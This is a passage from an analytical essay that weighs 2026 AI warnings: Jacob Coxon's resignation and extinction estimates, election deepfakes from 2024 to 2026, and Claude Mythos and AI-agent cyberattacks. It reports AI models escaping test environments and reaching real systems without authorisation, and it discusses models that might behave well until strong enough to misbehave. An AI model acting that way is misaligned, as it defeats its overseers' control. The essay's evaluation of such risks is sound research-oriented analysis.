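On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that "this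 is not a marketing stunt".

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). People were therefore still listening after three years in which AI systems had not ended the world. Views measure attention rather than belief, but they fit the 2023 reply about impressive progress better than the fear that the public would get bored.

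Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards and carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

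The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on course to find one, though he considered the risk from current systems low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building AI. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*).

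Unlike the 2023 statements, these warnings have dates, and Hubinger's has a probability. Writers began changing both details almost at once. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and paddo changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward from 2036 to about 2030.

### What the sceptics said

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained that nobody had asked Coxon or Hubinger hard questions, though he did not think either was putting on an act. Hubinger's figure seemed to him "plucked out of thin air", and he said no interviewer had tried to find out where it came from. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. Ball remarked that he could have made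 up that story without inside knowledge.

In a second essay, in the magazine *Prospect*, Ball observed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the warnings in a book in 2014. Journalists had assumed that people who make a technology know best what it will do. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replying, "Wow. Oh my god."

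Ball is right to question the number but wrong to imply that it's illegitimate because it isn't based on a calculation. People have to estimate the chances of unprecedented events somehow, and an honest guess of 10% is more informative than the word "could". But nobody can check whether Hubinger's guesses about extinction are calibrated, because there are no past cases to score. His job gives him no special standing on the figure, but he leads Anthropic's work on controlling superintelligence, so he can speak with authority about whether the company has a plan for it. His admission that it does not was more valuable than the percentage but received less attention.

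The hacking incident can also be read as a security failure at OpenAI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. People could have shut the model down at any time if they had been watching. On this reading, saying that the AI "went rogue" excuses the company. This is a fair correction to the coverage, but a much weaker answer to Coxon, whose main accusation was that the companies were careless.

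Jones (2026) made the charge of false alarm outright in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He argued that technology executives had been announcing imminent and unimaginable risks for years, that none had materialised, and that journalists had repeated the executives' round numbers without asking for evidence. To support the claim about imminent risks, he linked to a news report on the May 2023 statement, whose signatories had not said that anything was imminent. Jones also called the danger of a rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure "very real", so his objection was mostly to the people giving the warnings and how they gave them.

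### What would count as evidence

The 2023 signatories were worried about systems that did not yet exist. If a danger depends on abilities that no system has, believers and sceptics both expect to survive until some system acquires them, so surviving that long cannot show which of them is right. The safe years since 2023 are evidence against the view that a model slightly larger than GPT-4 would probably be fatal, and weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view that disaster could come at almost any point. They provide very little evidence about the fear as the Center for AI Safety stated it.

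Better evidence will have to come from the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The warning would gain support if models kept escaping confinement with their normal safeguards on and competent people watching, or if control methods worked less well as models became more capable. It would gain more support if AI systems took over improving AI and progress then became too fast for their developers to follow.

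A long stall in capabilities would weaken the warning, and so would an argument for safety that outside experts had examined and accepted, as physicists did with the collider. Years of good behaviour by systems more capable than people, with real opportunities to seize money or computers, would also be reassuring. Some warners would object that a clever enough system might behave well until it was strong enough to misbehave successfully. They could be right, but if they take both good and bad behaviour as consistent with danger, nothing a system does can count as evidence against their view. To make that view testable, they need tests that examine a model's internal workings and can distinguish a trustworthy model from one that is waiting to misbehave.

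The 2023 letter and statement gave no time period, so nobody can say that they were false alarms, that they were early or that they have proved correct. Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade and Hubinger's to September 2036. If people are still alive then, a sceptic who said 0% will have been only slightly more accurate than someone who said 10%, and whether anyone has found the plan that Anthropic lacked will matter more than the date.

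## Deepfakes in elections from 2024 to 2026

Unlike the extinction statements, the warnings about AI in elections were about a specific year. In 2024, India, Indonesia, Britain, the United States and dozens of other countries were due to vote. By then, anyone could clone a voice or make a convincing fake photograph with a cheap online tool, so the technical difficulty that may have deterred forgers in 2020 had mostly gone.

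In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its yearly survey of experts on global risks. The experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war, and the Forum warned that AI was amplifying distorted information "that could destabilize societies". Many people expected that year's American presidential race to be the "first AI election". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes earlier warnings from experts that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, while intelligence officials released reports on foreign groups already experimenting with the technology.

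The Forum's ranking is less of a forecast than it sounds, because its experts rated how much damage each risk would do, and the category covered every kind of falsehood, whether or not it involved AI. The prediction of a flood of deepfakes is easier to check.

### Three famous fakes

The example that alarmed people most came from Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, a recording appeared on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the 48 hours before a vote, which made it hard to spread the denial, and Facebook's rule against deepfakes covered only video. Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer,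 and the recording became known abroad as the deepfake that may have swung an election.

Nobody has shown that the recording changed which party came first. Fico's party, Smer, beat Šimečka's by about five percentage points. To have changed the order, the recording would have had to switch about one voter in 40 from Šimečka's party to Fico's within two days. That is possible, but far more than political advertising usually achieves.

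In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a telephone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them not to vote in that week's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls and later said he did it to alert people to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, fined him $6 million. Biden won the primary easily, even though his name was not on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in.

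That August, Donald Trump posted pictures implying that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Many of these women were AI-generated and came from a post labelled as satire, but two of the pictures were real photographs of a Trump supporter who liked Swift's music. Another picture showed Swift herself asking people to vote for Trump, and it is unclear whether its maker used AI. Swift responded that she wanted to combat misinformation "with the truth" and endorsed Kamala Harris, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI. If the pictures affected the race, they may well have hurt Trump's campaign.

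None of the three matched the example Adam Schiff asked his colleagues to imagine in 2019, a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe.

### Seventy-eight cases

Famous fakes are a poor sample because they usually become famous by alarming people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined a much larger collection. They reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of uses of AI to make political content during the 2024 elections, and asked whether each use was meant to deceive. They counted showing a candidate saying something they had never said as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's mistaken answer to an honest question, or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech.

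In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently just trying to improve their material. One Californian candidate had lost his voice to laryngitis, so he typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid retribution from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan had originally written that most of the uses were not deceptive and then corrected this to half. (It is 39 out of 74, a slight majority, if one leaves out four financial scams that used politicians' faces.)

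They then estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor, a video editor or someone skilled in Photoshop. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were still much more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the American election, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In India, somebody edited a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, cutting the word "not" from his statement that Narendra Modi would not win.

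The cost estimate is the most useful part of the study, but it is easy to overgeneralize. By that estimate, a forger who wanted one clip and had a few hundred dollars did not need AI, but 500 different clips would cost $150,000 at $300 each, and a small fraction of that with AI. The study also classifies fakes by the forger's intention, which leaves out how they are used later. The pictures of Swift's fans began as labelled satire and became misleading when Trump reposted them as though they were real.

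Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these fakes had little impact because demand for misinformation is limited and AI does not make it cheaper to reach people. Simon, Altay and Mercier had made a similar argument about chatbots. Better fakes win over few new believers, because people who already dislike a candidate will accept a crude fake and people who like the candidate will reject even a good one. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters, because people there already have all the misinformation they want.

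Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that AI can do little to make an unknown source trustworthy. A poor video from an old smartphone will have much more impact if the BBC shares it than a high-quality video from an ordinary social media user. News organisations that people trust would ruin themselves by publishing fakes. The argument is persuasive about anonymous forgers, but less so about Trump, who posted the Swift pictures himself to followers who trusted him.

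The argument also doesn't cover fakes that are not meant to fool anyone. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to make a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Golkar also backed Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses. He softened his image with a likeable AI-generated cartoon of himself and won the presidency. The cartoon could improve voters' opinion of him even if they knew it wasn't real, though nobody has measured how many votes it won.

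### What the counts leave out

Other counts from 2024 were also low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation during the British general election and 11 during that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined. Vice reported that the institute had found almost no evidence that AI affected the results. In December 2024 Meta reported that AI-made content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the year's major elections.

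These figures count only what somebody noticed, recognised as AI and recorded. Researchers writing for Brookings, an American think tank, noted that their database and three similar ones each had fewer than 100 examples. A Purdue University database, which also included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017, had just under 500. The researchers considered even that far from representative of what was online. No public database covers private messages. A trader at a bazaar in Jaipur told NPR that he had received AI-generated memes that way during India's election.

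Meta's percentage depends on what its fact-checkers chose to check, and they may have missed convincing fakes more often than crude ones. The company also had an interest in a low number, since it makes AI models and runs the platforms on which the fakes would have spread.

Even a complete list of fakes would not show how many votes they changed. A deepfake that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close race, but opinion polls, which commonly have a margin of error of about three points, would not detect it. To measure an effect that small, researchers have to compare similar groups of people who did and did not see the fake, and in 2024 they mostly could not tell who had seen it. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear evidence that AI had influenced the American result and quoted experts who cautioned that the full story was not yet known.

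The counts are therefore weak evidence against small effects, but much better evidence against the flood of deepfakes that people had forecast, which would have shown up even in patchy databases.

### Whether precautions prevented the harm

Governments and companies had prepared for the 2024 elections, and some could claim to have averted the harm. In February, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich promising to help detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. That same month, the FCC ruled that the existing law on artificial voices in robocalls covered AI-generated voices. Sixteen U.S. states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to PolitiFact. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the U.S. election.

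OpenAI did not say how many of the quarter of a million requests ChatGPT refused were meant to deceive anyone, and many may have been meant as jokes. People who did want to deceive voters could use free open-weight models or, from August 2024, X's chatbot, Grok, which would make pictures of the candidates with few restrictions. If ChatGPT's refusals had been preventing a large number of deceptive pictures, people should have made them with Grok instead. Grok's users made plenty of pictures of politicians, but nobody has identified one that deceived voters on a scale that could have changed the result.

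Safeguards still had gaps two years later. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again that October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

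The FCC may have deterred imitators when it fined Kramer for his robocall. The fine was large and well publicised, and no later call in the 2024 campaign became as notorious. However, the FCC could have fined him without anyone having warned about AI. Rules against deceptive robocalls were already years old when he broke them, and as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, he could have hired an impersonator to record the same message. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of separate criminal charges in 2025.

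The state laws can hardly explain why AI-generated ads were scarce in 2024. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that researchers at Wesleyan University detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in that year's campaigns nationwide, including in the 34 states that had not passed a law. By March 2026, 28 states had one, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and campaigns went on to spend thousands of times as much on AI ads as in 2024.

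Most of these laws require campaigns to disclose their use of AI rather than banning it, and states have rarely enforced them. Oregon's law was two years old when officials investigated Jonathan Lockwood, who had posted many AI videos while losing a Republican congressional primary. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, described him as a test case. California adopted a stricter law in September 2024 that required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, but a federal judge struck it down the following year. Congress considered a similar restriction in 1912, when photo retouching was the new worry. The bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate.

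A simpler explanation for 2024 is that campaigns thought AI would put voters off. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024), based on interviews with seven political campaigns and 23 companies selling AI tools, reported that only a handful of candidates were using the tools. Three of the companies said campaigns had agreed to buy only if the public would never find out. Much of the hesitation came from the campaigns' own polls, which showed that voters were nervous about AI.

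The warnings may have helped make voters nervous about deepfakes. If so, they did prevent some deepfakes, though by making ordinary campaigns embarrassed to use them and not by stopping forgers. Nobody has tested this idea, and campaigns were no longer holding back by the next election.

### The midterms of 2026

For the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), researchers counted AI ads in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. They followed news reports about such ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI visuals in the political ads they already tracked. They used estimates from AdImpact, which monitors advertising, for the cost of airing each ad, and their running totals rose quickly.

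| Date of count, 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with no AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher figure from the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the ads. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, thinks Republicans adopted AI first because their leaders have publicly supported the technology, so their voters are less likely to object.

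The total is more informative than the multiple, because almost any sum looks large beside $50,000. AI ads were a small part of the campaign, at least at first. When the Wesleyan Media Project made its May count, total spending was close to $2 billion, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, so the AI ads it had found made up about 1%. The true share was probably higher. Michael Franz, another director, said the project could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash, but missed less obvious uses.

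All these figures measure how much campaigns used AI, not how much they deceived people. An ad could be counted because someone had used AI to generate a handshake instead of paying for stock footage. The cartoonish videos promoting Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, worked more like internet memes than deepfakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026).

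The Texas Senate race came much closer to what people had feared. In March 2026 the national Republican committee for Senate races published an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, read out real posts from his X account, according to PolitiFact. A later ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed a synthetic Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, but Axios, describing what appears to be the same ad, reports that it combined things Talarico had really said, left out some of the context and altered some of the wording.

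On either account, Talarico never gave the speech, so the ad deceived anyone who took it for real footage. Whether it also deceived people about his opinions depends on how much the changes altered the meaning of his words. Attack ads have long distorted opponents' views with clipped quotations and a grave narrator, and an ad like this one does so more vividly.

A political ad without an AI disclaimer is not necessarily deceptive or illegal. Essentially no federal legislation covers these disclaimers, and state laws differ. Florida requires a label on every use of AI in a political ad, while Michigan requires one only on deceptive uses. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an unlabelled ad from a Republican campaign for governor, and the Republican replied that it was satire.

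The finding that over 70% of the ads lacked disclosure may also be an underestimate. The researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers, which turns up only ads that have them. Campaigns have a reason to omit the label, since an experiment reported by Marketplace (2024) suggested that AI labels might backfire on candidates. People who saw the ads without a label generally attributed the effects to something like video editing rather than AI, so a campaign that omitted the label could expect many viewers not to notice the use of AI.

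### Whether the ads changed votes

No study has yet shown that AI ads changed the result of any race in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met at Georgetown University just before the midterms still had basic questions about how effective the technology is. Republicans paid for nearly 90% of the advertising in the October count, so comparing candidates who used AI with those who did not would mostly compare the two parties and would help little in measuring the ads' effect.

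Experts disagree even about whether such ads help the people who pay for them. Ridout expects some voters to absorb an ad's false content even when they can see that AI made it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with negative feelings about that person, even if they know the scene is synthetic. Dan's experiment, in which deepfake videos damaged politicians' reputations, makes this plausible but did not measure votes.

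Sarah Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's news stories on readers in 2019, thought Paxton would have done better to present the quotations on their own, because voters on both sides distrust AI. Talarico's campaign also counted on that distrust, and one of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Some of these videos may never have been meant for undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that videos like Pratt's spread mainly among online admirers, who can supply money and followers but mostly cannot vote in Los Angeles.

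Nate Persily of Stanford University thinks the main harm lies elsewhere, in the liar's dividend.

Heavy use of AI in election advertising arrived two years later than people had expected. The predicted harm, however, was that forgers and foreign states would deceive voters on a scale that could change results, and there is no good evidence that anyone did so in 2024 or 2026. Nor is there good evidence that this happened in the 2020 election, despite a warning in 2019. The forecasters also paid too little attention to official campaigns and their allies, which put their names on their ads and pay television stations and platforms to show them.

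This also weakens the sceptics' case. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, but a party with $187 million can pay to reach them. Simon and Altay expected trusted sources to avoid fakes in order to protect their reputations, but for many voters the most trusted source during an election is their own party. Foreign operators have also looked for ways to reach people through sources they trust. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some of the outlets had published them.

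Researchers can at least look for an effect of the 2026 ads on votes. Political scientists already estimate the effect of ordinary television advertising by comparing neighbouring counties that see different ads because they receive different stations. A robocall or an anonymous clip leaves no record of who heard or saw it, but a paid television ad has a known sponsor, date and area. If voters who saw Paxton's deepfake of Talarico changed their voting preferences more than similar voters who saw an ordinary attack ad, and many of them thought the footage was real, that would make a strong case that the old warning was premature rather than wrong.

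## Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks of 2026

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was easier to check than warnings about election deepfakes, because it concerned software flaws, which other people can find, test and fix. Researchers studying deepfakes could only estimate how many votes a fake might have changed.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known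 for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. It was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The maintainers had already fixed both.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, including some who might not handle them safely, and wrote that the consequences "could be severe". It warned that without safeguards, such models could make cyberattacks of all kinds "much more frequent and destructive". Like OpenAI in 2019, the company gave no probability. It also gave no date, but said AI would probably advance a good deal "over just the next few months".

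Project Glasswing was the plan for using those months to repair software before attackers had anything comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

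The plan made withholding Mythos easier to justify than withholding GPT-2 had been. In 2019 the EFF had objected that there was no fix for people's readiness to believe what they read. Programmers can fix software vulnerabilities, so a delay is useful if they spend it making repairs.

### "Terrifying" or incremental

Journalists immediately compared the announcement with that of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* described Anthropic as repeating what OpenAI had done seven years earlier, but with real evidence this time. It quoted Simon Willison, who thought calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to be warranted in this case.

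The computer scientist Cal Newport was less generous in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a reply to a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman. Friedman had written that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure system. Newport replied that the ability was not new. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, and Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding over 500 previously unknown ones. On CyberGym, a test that uses past vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid progress but not a "nightmarish leap". He also cited researchers who had shown small, cheap, freely available models some of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had highlighted, and found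 that those models spotted them too.

The evidence from small models is weaker than Newport made it sound. A reader pointed out under his essay that the startup AISLE, which ran the experiment, had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. A model that recognises a flaw in code it is given might still never find that flaw in a whole program. AISLE described its results as an upper limit on what the small models could do unaided.

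Newport's argument about CyberGym was stronger, and Anthropic later raised the score for Opus 4.6 to 74%, which narrows the gap to nine points. But CyberGym was a poor measure of the difference, because Mythos Preview had roughly reached the practical maximum and had little room to show a bigger lead. On a harder test, which required working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A critic Newport cites objected that the Firefox attack needed some common protections switched off. That makes the attack less alarming in practice, but it doesn't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6.

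Other sceptics searched for the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic claimed and found only one public record that named Glasswing. A low count was likely even if Anthropic was telling the truth, because researchers conventionally wait up to 90 days before publishing a vulnerability, and some vendors issue fixes without public notice.

Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used code library, but four were mistaken and the fifth was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than earlier tools had. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. It was therefore a fair test of what Mythos Preview added to existing AI, which was very little. However, the result is a poor guide to the danger for software that has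 been checked less carefully.

In May the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that warnings like Anthropic's belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender objected partly because such warnings distract from harm AI companies are already doing, which could be true even of an accurate warning. But it was becoming hard to argue that the claims were unsubstantiated.

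### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the fullest independent assessment, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. It considers finding vulnerabilities separately from developing exploits, since an attacker needs to do both and a model may be much better at one than the other.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and plotted each model's score against its date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress had continued at its earlier pace, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

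Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and had come out without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI traced part of this argument to a mix-up between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners had received a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Still, the two models' intervals overlap, so the evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is stronger than the evidence for how far it led its nearest rival.

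Mythos's effect on the discovery of vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also just received a lot of free computing and a strong reason to look. An older model given as much computing might have found many of the same flaws, and there is some evidence that it would have. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-generated bug reports had been laughable for months and then suddenly became good, and that this happened before Anthropic's announcement.

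Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding software flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked the real flaws better. This matters because somebody has to check every report, and open-source maintainers are often volunteers.

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, gives figures for the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

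| Vulnerabilities rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

About 91% of the assessed reports were valid, although 28% described a real flaw that was less serious than the model had estimated. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes the figures more credible than if the company had assessed its own product alone. The 530 include some reports that went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the remaining 4,450 will contain a higher share of mistakes.

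The last row of the table is the worrying one, because maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and a typical fix took two weeks, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Glasswing's head start helped only to the extent that people could write fixes and persuade everyone else to install them.

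### Nine weeks later

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to mythos.one, a website that summarises the company's announcements, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some fields, but only for trusted partners. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks and far better than Opus 4.8.

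The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, compared with nine months for the full GPT-2, and got it with the most worrying abilities restricted. The short wait could mean that the danger was never so great, as a sceptic might argue, or that Anthropic had found a way to sell most of the model's abilities without the hazardous ones. The restrictions work only if the company can recognise a dangerous request and knows who its trusted customers are. In October Anthropic extended the arrangement into three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

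### The autumn attacks

By September the argument had moved on to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected similar objections from other security experts. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said a leading model had no chance of copying itself onto ordinary computers, since it needs machines that are "functionally supercomputers".

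Tait's point is a good answer to fears of a runaway model, but it does not cover criminals who deliberately run smaller models. Many criminals were soon doing this.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI agent look for weaknesses in a network, choose tools and try again when something fails. Security teams had built such frameworks to test their own defences. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that the attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to a company's model without permission. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, but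 AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Switzerland confirmed its first five cases that week. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that attackers got in four times, including at two of the three critical infrastructure operators they targeted, but caused no major disruption. Four in five is not a reliable success rate, because companies came forward voluntarily and one that repelled an attack may never have noticed it. Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reports that the agents used easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, and advises companies to install critical updates within 24 hours. Constantin's *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes the agency's director reassuring the public that agents "cannot get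 into a system" without a flaw, which is true, but most organisations have flaws in their systems.

The largest numbers come from Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. Officials suspect that AI played a part in many of the breaches, but the regulator counts them whatever their cause, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports.

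The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

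The FBI's announcement centred on ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July that attackers were abusing by August. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the site that hosted it, on 8 October. By 24 November an internet search had found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the framework's removal. Some belong to researchers and security teams, but the removal evidently did little to stop ARTEX, just as withdrawing the DeepNude app in 2019 had done little to stop that app.

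These reports are vague about scale, and agencies whose job is to warn about cyberattacks have some interest in making the threat look alarming. Still, several governments independently described the same tools and methods within a few weeks. Private firms noticed the attacks too. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a specialist who spent a November weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the firms he called for help were already at capacity.

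### Lawson's objection

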